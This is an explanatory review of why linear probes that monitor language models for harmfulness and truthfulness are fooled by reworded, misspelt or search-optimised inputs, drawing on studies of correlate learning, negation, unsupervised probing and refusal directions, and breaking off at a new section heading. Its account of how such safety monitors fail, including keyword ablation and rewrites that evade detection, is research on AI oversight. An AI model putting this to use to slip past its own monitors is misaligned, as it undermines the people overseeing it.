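# Adversarial inputs that fool linear probes for harmfulness and truthfulness

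## What a linear probe measures and what it means to fool one

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, from the numbers a language model computes as it processes that text. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016 to study image classifiers, and AI companies now use it for safety monitoring. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Anthropic built a probe into a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, because the model has already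 computed the numbers they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier model.

A probe's score can also change a lot when nothing relevant has changed. A misspelt name or an unusual word order may be enough to make a probe score a true statement as false. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the cause determines whether better training data, a better model or a better-placed probe would fix it. The cause also matters for a newer use of probes, which is to train the model on their scores, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

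### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most probes read the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that each layer passes to the next. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and whoever builds a probe must choose which to read.

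Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial and error. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, an early study of truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that layers near the input carry low-level features, while the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token. They tried five layers from the middle of the network to its end. The best was the 20th of 32 in one model and the 16th in another. Several layers can work about equally well. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) chose a layer separately for each of eight overlapping sets of training prompts, and the chosen layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from layer 12 to layer 23.

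These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. This makes the end of a statement the natural place to look for a property of the whole. Marks and Tegmark (2023) checked this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran Llama 2 13B on a prompt stating that Toronto is in Canada, saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. If a copied activation moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE, it carried something the output depends on. Activations over the statement's last word and the full stop after it had this effect. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because reading the last word was less reliable. Activations there sometimes grouped by the word itself, with every statement ending in "China" in one cluster whether true or false.

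Other probes use several tokens. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight. Some probes score every token and average the scores, and others learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared these schemes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations and found that the best one depends on the behaviour and the data.

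### From labelled examples to a score

Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests shows the procedure in full.

1. Collect labelled texts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words: "How can I kill a Python process?" sits opposite "How can I kill a person?"
2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activation h at the chosen layer and position.
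3. Standardise each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that none dominates merely because its values are large.
4. Find a vector w, the probe direction, and a number b, the offset, such that the score w·h + b comes out high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones.
5. Test the probe on kinds of prompt that were not in the training set.

Logistic regression and difference of means are two common ways to fit a probe. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference of means needs no optimisation. It sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other, μ⁺ − μ⁻. Setting the offset b to −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

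A probe's direction w can differ from the direction the model uses to represent truth. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two are not at right angles. Variation in the unrelated feature then affects any measurement along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this effect, which separates the training data better but leaves w pointing away from the truth direction. They found signs of this when they added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction moved Llama 2 13B 77% of the way towards treating the false statements as true, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. High accuracy on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that w is the direction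 the model uses.

The usual reason for keeping a probe linear, given in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy with a convoluted boundary that corresponds to no direction in the model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model might represent truth along a direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so keeping track of truth helps to predict the text that follows. A one-layer model they trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly.

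### Distance to the boundary

The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The distance from an activation h to this boundary is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The activation h = (3, 1) scores 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Since ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, h lies 8/5 = 1.6 from the boundary. The shortest way across is directly opposite to w. A step of length 1.6 in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) leads to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero. A step of (4, −3) from h leads to (7, −2). This step has length 5, more than three times as long, but the score is still 21 − 8 − 5 = 8 because the step is at right angles to w.

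A displacement δ changes the score by w·δ, so only the part of δ that lies along w matters. A small change in a model's activations can therefore flip the probe's classification if it lies along w, while even a large change perpendicular to w leaves the score the same. An activation's distance from the decision boundary measures the safety margin better than the raw score does, because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the boundary. But this distance is between activations, and people edit text, so an edit can fool the probe only if some permissible wording shifts the activation far enough along w.

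### What truth and harmfulness probes learn from

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by taking a value from another row of the same table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was a forerunner of the linear truth probe but not strictly a linear probe itself. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT whether each statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell proposed that such a classifier could mark or delete a model's false statements before a user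 saw them.

Marks and Tegmark moved to truly linear probes and to simpler, templated statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Their probes generalized across unrelated topics. A probe trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in Llama 2 13B and 70B. They also checked whether the probes might only be detecting how probable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most likely next country is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on data of this kind, so the truth probes must have used something more than probability. These 2023 results cover small or mid-sized models and uncontroversial facts, and they matter now mainly as the origin of the method.

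Harmfulness is less clearly defined than the truth of a statement like "Paris is in France." The XSTest label records what a well-calibrated model ought to refuse, and a company's label records its own policy. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their domain partly because harmful requests there closely resemble ordinary questions from people defending a network. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges between user and model, and in training they average the probe's score over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't get a whole exchange flagged. Their probe screens exchanges first, and in a month-long trial on live traffic it passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Probes for related properties work the same way, such as the one McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built in *Detecting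 High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) to detect conversations with serious real-world stakes.

### Ranking and threshold

To act on a probe's scores, an operator sets a threshold and treats every example above it as positive. Accuracy is the share of examples classified correctly at that threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 when negatives tend to score higher. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) obtained an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's statements before altering the wording.

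A probe's accuracy can fall sharply while its AUROC stays perfect. In this invented example, a probe scores four true and four false statements and classifies any statement that scores above zero as true.

| Condition | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Accuracy at the best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3, 2, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −2, −3 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
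| All reworded, every score falls by 4 | −1, −2, −2, −3 | −5, −6, −6, −7 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| All reworded, scores scrambled | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.5 |

Both rewordings cut accuracy to 50%. Moving the threshold to −4 restores the lost accuracy after the uniform fall, but no threshold helps much after the scrambling. The new threshold works only because every statement's score fell by the same amount. If someone rewords only the true statements, their scores become −1, −2, −2 and −3, identical to those of the untouched false statements, and AUROC drops to 0.5. An operator would need to know which inputs had been reworded to correct for this.

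Real cases tend to mix the two faults. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences generated by OPT. Using the 28th layer, it reached only 64% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.76, and their classifiers tended to label too many sentences as true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, depending on the model. The ranking also worsened, with AUROCs falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so a new threshold would have recovered only part of the loss.

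AUROC overstates how useful a probe is for monitoring heavy traffic, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a million harmless requests a day would set off 100,000 alarms. Engineers therefore report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of positives the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of negatives. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three typing errors to each message, and the AUROC of a probe for malicious prompts fell from 0.998 to 0.993. Its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious prompts it missed rose more than fivefold.

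### What counts as an adversarial input

A property-preserving change is an edit that does not alter the truth or harmfulness of a text. An adversarial input is a text in which such a change moves the score enough to make the reading wrong, whether or not anyone intended it. Azaria and Mitchell's paper contains an early example, which nobody had set out to find. Their classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true. Misspelling his surname as "Duarnt" lowered the probability to 0.71, which is still on the correct side of one half. Using "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player, lowered it to 0.05, so only this change produced an adversarial input.

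The definition leaves out the opposite failure, where an edit changes the property but the score stays the same. For example, inserting "not" into a true statement makes it false, but a probe may still score it as true. It is also not always clear that an edit preserves the property, so some apparent probe failures will be cases where the edit changed it. David and colleagues ask whether a human reader would see the same intent in both versions. They had a language model judge the pairs, and it agreed that the intent was the same in 94.6% of cases.

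Adversarial inputs arise in three ways. Ordinary noise is the typos and missing punctuation that users produce without thinking. Hand-designed edits are changes that a researcher chooses because they should not matter. For example, Haller and colleagues translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged others into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Optimised inputs come from a search that tries many changes and keeps those that move the probe's score in the wrong direction.

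The geometry of the boundary suggests why search is much more dangerous than noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically changes the score by about 1/64 (1/√4,096) as much as a displacement of the same length along w. Typos do not push activations in truly random directions, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it explains how a probe can classify text correctly despite most accidental changes and still have a boundary close by. Good results on noisy text therefore do not rule out a search finding inputs that fool the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did little to stop attackers who adapt to the probe.

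### Where the fault can lie

When "basketeer" makes a probe classify a true statement as false, the error could have several causes. One is that the probe may have learned the wrong feature. Any w that separates the training examples does well in training, so if the true statements also share a familiar phrasing, w may partly track familiarity. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show how easily this can happen with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. In a standard evaluation, text lengths and position in the conversation were enough to identify the injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any access to the model.

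The fault may instead lie in the model's own representation. If the model has never learned what a basketeer is, its activations may contain nothing that marks the statement as true. Training a new probe on the altered texts tests for this. If the new probe works, the information was still there and the old probe missed it. Otherwise, the property is no longer linearly separable at that layer and position, though it may survive in some other form. Haller and colleagues ran this test for truth and found that the separation weakened as the wording grew stranger. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, found that probes trained and tested on each kind of data separately still did well. These findings can both be right, since the two studies examined different properties and different changes.

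A probe may also fail because of the position it reads. David and colleagues found that the disturbance a typo causes in later activations falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A typo in the last word could therefore fool a probe that reads only the end of a message, while the same typo two lines earlier would barely affect it, even if the probe's direction is sound and the model interprets the text correctly.

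A fourth explanation, the general theory of adversarial examples, applies to all of these locations. It grew out of work on image classifiers, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can flip the label. According to one influential account, learned classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but that a small permitted change can reverse. These features could come from the model's representation or from the probe fitted to it, and they would be present at every position. If this account holds for probes, better training data, a stronger model and a better choice of token would each make adversarial inputs rarer, but a determined search would still find them.

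## The view that probes learn a correlate of the property

The first explanation of probe failure is that the probe has learned a correlate, a feature that accompanied truth or harmfulness in the training set. An edit that changes the correlate then changes the probe's score without changing the text's truth or harmfulness.

A simplified case shows how a probe can learn a correlate of truth and still be accurate on its training data. Suppose a model represents truth along a direction u and encyclopaedic style along a direction v at right angles to it, so a statement's activation is h = t·u + c·v. Here t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and c is +1 for statements in encyclopaedic style and −1 for the rest. Suppose c matches t in 99% of the training statements in each class. The average of c is then 0.98 among true statements and −0.98 among false ones, so the difference-of-means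 direction is 2(u + 0.98v). If u has length 1 and v has length 2, a statement's score is 2t + 7.84c, which always has the same sign as c. The probe therefore classifies 99% of the training statements correctly but misclassifies every statement where c and t differ. Logistic regression could use the 1% of exceptions to find u. Without exceptions, its direction would also lie closer to v, because the longer direction separates the classes with smaller weights.

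### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested truth probes on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a small neural network, for Meta's LLaMA 30B and trained it on activations from three of the model's last nine layers. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

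| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Other topics, no negations | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other topics, no negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All topics, plus negations from the other of the two topics | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would misjudge the negation of every statement it had judged correctly, so its accuracy on negated facts would be roughly 18%. The actual accuracy was about 40%, so negation did change the scores, but not reliably enough for the probe to judge most negated facts correctly. Negation changes the truth of a statement, so negated statements are not adversarial inputs, but the errors on them also suggest that the score tracks something other than truth. The strongest evidence is in the last row of the table, where probes trained on the original forms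 of the test statements and on hundreds of negated statements about another topic did only slightly better than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that more data cannot fully solve the problem. A labelled training set can contain only statements that people can label with confidence, and among these, truth nearly coincides with being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. Separating truth from scientific acceptance would require true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can reliably list those. The argument has little force for a probe that checks which country a city is in, but it matters much more for judging statements whose truth people don't know, which is the use that makes truth probes attractive.

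Some correlates are easier to separate from the property. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims, and Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreement in their data to separate the two. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the user is right and the model honestly agrees. A probe that has learned only to detect agreement misclassifies these examples. Bajwa and Poesio cite the negation results as a reason to rely on tests outside the training distribution.

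### Contrast-consistent search

Labels bring human opinion into the probe, so one response is to train it without them. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair: x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No".
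2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, do the same for "No", and divide by the standard deviations. This is meant to stop the probe from simply reading the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that outputs a probability p, choosing its weights to minimise [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², summed over all pairs.

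The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. Researchers use labels only at the end, to decide which of the probe's two outputs means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this objective without detecting truth. Suppose a probe outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻, where h is any feature of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it mentions an animal. The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. The animal detector therefore achieves a perfect loss. Their second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing the loss, under a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities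 alike. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, both probabilities are replaced by one minus their value.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on judging whether film reviews are positive. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews, which had been high, fell to 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random initialization. Two other methods that use no labels failed in the same way. In a plot of the activations, the prompts grouped most clearly by the added word and less clearly by sentiment, so sentiment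 was available to the probes but a more prominent feature displaced it.

Opinions are more common in real data than stray insertions of the word "banana", and a second experiment tested their effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated a randomly chosen verdict as hers before asking about the review. The probes then predicted Alice's verdict, largely regardless of what the review said. With an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions), the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

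### Cluster normalisation as a reply

The word "banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it should push both probabilities the same way and violate consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a linear probe can still use the word because it interacts with the answer. Suppose that, along some direction, changing the answer from "negative" to "positive" raises the activation by 6 in banana prompts and by 2 in shed prompts. Step 2 subtracts the average rise of 4, which leaves +2 for banana prompts and −2 for shed prompts. The result differs between the two texts of a pair and its sign depends only on the added word, which is the kind of feature the loss favours.

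To fix this, they group similar prompts and normalise each group separately. If the groups are banana prompts and shed prompts, the method subtracts 6 from one and 2 from the other, which leaves nothing for the probe to exploit. To avoid also removing the information about truth, they cluster the prompts by the average of the two activations in each pair, where the difference between the true and the false answer should cancel. With Mistral-7B, an open model, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% on prompts with random words and from 56% to 77% on prompts with Alice's opinion.

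Laurito and colleagues also found milder effects than Farquhar and colleagues on prompts designed to mislead. The Mistral probes had poor accuracy on the reviews, but few of them learned Alice's opinion. Probes on other models learned it more often, though still less often than those on Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues had also tested prompts that described Alice's general attitude without stating her verdicts, and almost half of their probes learned her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three other models, where the ordinary method already did well. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", accuracy was 76% with or without cluster normalisation, against about 66% with a plain prompt. Removing a distracting feature does not show whether a probe detects what the model knows or what a character in the text would say.

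These experiments are weaker evidence about probes trained with labels. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on the random-word prompts because "banana" and "shed" were unrelated to the labels, so using them would not have helped the probe predict the labels. The risk for a labelled probe is that it learns a prominent feature that correlates with the label.

### Trigger words and phrasing in harmfulness probes

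Datasets of harmful and harmless requests are full of such features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its input was the last token's activations at the last layer. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two public collections. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

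| Harmful training set | Held-out requests from the training sets | Dolly (harmless, unseen) | HarmBench (harmful, unseen) | AdvBench (harmful, unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

With Llama 3.1, the probes on the 70-billion-parameter model caught fewer unseen harmful requests than those on the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference between questions and instructions could explain most of the second row. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify nearly every harmful instruction as harmless.

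To test how well wording alone separates the classes, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a text by how typical its words and short phrases are of each class. Its accuracy on held-out requests from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets, nearly matching the probes. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, but it doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can both score near 100% using different features.

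Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes caught at least 98% of the original requests, but they also flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, false alarms fell from 79% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-14B they fell from 74% to 0.2%, and with Gemma-3-4b, the smallest model, from 76% to 17%. The rewrites and their paraphrases are both harmless, so paraphrasing preserves the property, and the rewrites that a probe flags are adversarial inputs in the strict sense.

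A flaw in the rewrites makes the effect of phrasing hard to isolate. GPT-4o had instructions to replace harmful words with innocent ones similar in sound or form, and one of the examples it received turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some rewrites must therefore have been very odd, and the paraphrase may have removed the oddness along with the phrasing.

Individual words matter too. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

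Changing the set-up made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all scored between 23% and 46% on AdvBench, and probes on base models did about as badly as those on instruction-tuned ones. Logistic regression and a small neural network also misclassified most of the rewrites. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. They concluded that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible but not certain, because they asked about the original datasets, not the rewrites, and a direct question may lead a model to form a judgement that is not in its activations when it only reads the request.

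### What an AUROC below 0.10 means

In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), removing the most predictive words from the test prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. The paper describes such probes as keyword counters.

A classifier that only counted keywords would have an AUROC of about 0.5 once the keywords were removed. An AUROC below 0.10 means that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one less than 10% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separate the two classes well, but the probe now usually scores benign prompts higher than malicious ones.

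A reversal like this can arise when the ablation affects one class much more than the other. Suppose malicious prompts score 4 and benign prompts score −1. If removing the telltale words lowers the malicious prompts to −3 and leaves the benign ones, which contained few such words, at −1, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. A probe that relied heavily on keywords would behave this way, so the result supports the correlate view. It doesn't show that the probe had learned nothing else, because losing a large contribution from keywords can outweigh a smaller contribution from meaning.

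The ablation may also remove the property itself. A request to build a bomb is no longer clearly malicious without the word "bomb", so a low score may be correct. The paper's other test avoids this problem by comparing benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed weaknesses on this test too, and training on such pairs improved them substantially in a small pilot.

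*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss for other behaviours, namely sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out tokens that openly reveal the behaviour, such as those in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

### How much of the collapse is a shifted threshold

Each of Wang and colleagues' unseen test sets contains only one class, so their accuracy figures give the share of scores on the correct side of the threshold set in training. They provide little information about whether the probe scores harmful requests above harmless ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, for example, the probe flagged 99.5% of the harmful originals and 79% of the harmless rewrites. If the flagged originals all scored 6 and the flagged rewrites all scored 2, a higher threshold would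 separate them. The two percentages are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.2 to almost 1.

Comparing the unseen datasets with each other is more informative. The Gemma-3-27b probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught none of the HarmBench requests but flagged 10% of the harmless requests in Dolly, so those harmless requests outscored every harmful one. Lowering the threshold enough to catch any HarmBench request would flag more than 10% of harmless traffic, which is useless for a monitor limited to a 1% false positive rate. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. At the thresholds that matter for monitoring, some of the failure therefore comes from how the probes rank requests. Over all thresholds, the Gemma probe could still have an AUROC as high as 0.90, so its accuracy of zero on HarmBench overstates how little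 it had learned.

In one case the threshold was clearly the main problem. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to distilled versions of those models, which had been trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse needlessly, the probes ranked prompts about as well as before, with AUROC changing by no more than 0.042 in either direction. But the share of harmless prompts they flagged at the same threshold rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

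The probes transferred even though distillation had rotated the difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, a fixed probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes when the direction rotates by θ, which would be 82% to 86% here. The transferred probes kept 88% to 98% on XSTest, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to w and so did not affect the probe's output. However, successful transfer is not evidence that a probe detects harmfulness, because correlates can transfer too. Directions for unrelated features, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts.

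*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, to show that a probe can rank the requests in each pair correctly and still fail as a filter. Scores also vary between pairs, so one threshold may not work for all of them. For example, the harmful and harmless requests might score 5 and 4 when the topic is explosives, but 1 and 0 when it is phishing. Any single threshold that catches the harmful phishing request will also block the harmless explosives request. Such a probe responds to both harmfulness and topic, and its scores vary more with topic.

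### Probes against keyword classifiers

If a probe only counts keywords, it should do no better than a classifier given only the text. Testing this requires prompts whose words don't reveal the label, such as those in XSTest. Tsatsos compared probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest, always using kinds of prompt that were absent from their training data. The best text-only classifier, which counts sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73. The probes beat it in every test split for all four models, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, which keyword counting can't explain.

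On OR-Bench, with the same XSTest training data, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts, all of which OR-Bench had selected because they sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The toxicity labels come from OR-Bench's automated moderation, so some of these errors may be disputable. Still, the probes rarely flagged ordinary instructions, which fits his interpretation well.

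Apparent harm is a more abstract correlate than a list of trigger words. It can depend on word order, context and the likely purpose of a request, none of which a character counter captures, but a request can appear harmful without being harmful. The results on XSTest therefore rule out only the crudest form of the correlate view, in which probes detect trigger words.

Probes for other properties show the same mixture. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, such as getting outside information or acting in the world. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B probes fell from 94% to 60%, while that of a word-count classifier fell from 83% to 39%. The probes had clearly learned something beyond the words themselves, but some of their accuracy depended on surface cues.

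Training on pairs of requests that differ only in harmfulness should make a probe less likely to learn a correlate, but such pairs are hard to write. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) had Claude write matched harmful and harmless requests from a pool of over 180,000 seed requests, keeping a running count of words that appeared on only one side. The word "never" was still skewed towards the harmful requests by 13,896 pairs, and "own" towards the harmless ones by 14,815. Another round of editing reduced these imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988. Data built to remove lexical cues therefore still contained them, and it may contain others that were not counted.

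### Harmfulness and refusal

Another possible correlate is the model's own refusal. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe for harmfulness might be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

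Harmless requests that a model refuses often sound dangerous, yet the model represents them similarly to other harmless requests. This suggests that the model represents more than the appearance of harm, which partly answers the view that probes learn a correlate of harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm, and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations changed its answer from the usual "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from the usual "Certainly" to "No". A direction that made the request seem more harmful would have kept the answer at "Certainly",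 so the refusal direction must instead promote words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 small models, including base models and models altered to remove refusal. Finding such a direction takes only 100 labelled examples per class. The word-count classifiers show that separability alone can't distinguish harm from its correlates, but these results make it unlikely that the correlate is refusal.

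Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. With the Qwen2 model, it correctly identified 75% of harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. Fine-tuning the model to accept harmful requests left the signal largely intact. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks can suppress the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction.

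A model can therefore represent harmfulness while a probe trained on its activations detects something else. Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it could also reflect correlates in those examples. They also found that this direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A probe trained on requests about weapons might then miss requests about fraud, even if it had learned no superficial cue, because the model represents the harm in a different direction.

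## The view that the model's own representation shifts with wording and context

A second explanation is that the model's own representation of truth changes with wording or context. On this view, true and false statements move closer together in activation space when their wording is unusual, or swap sides after certain conversations. A probe would then fail even if its direction was right for the texts in its training set. Better training data would not help in this case, although it should repair a probe that has learned a correlate of truth.

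### What a second probe can reveal

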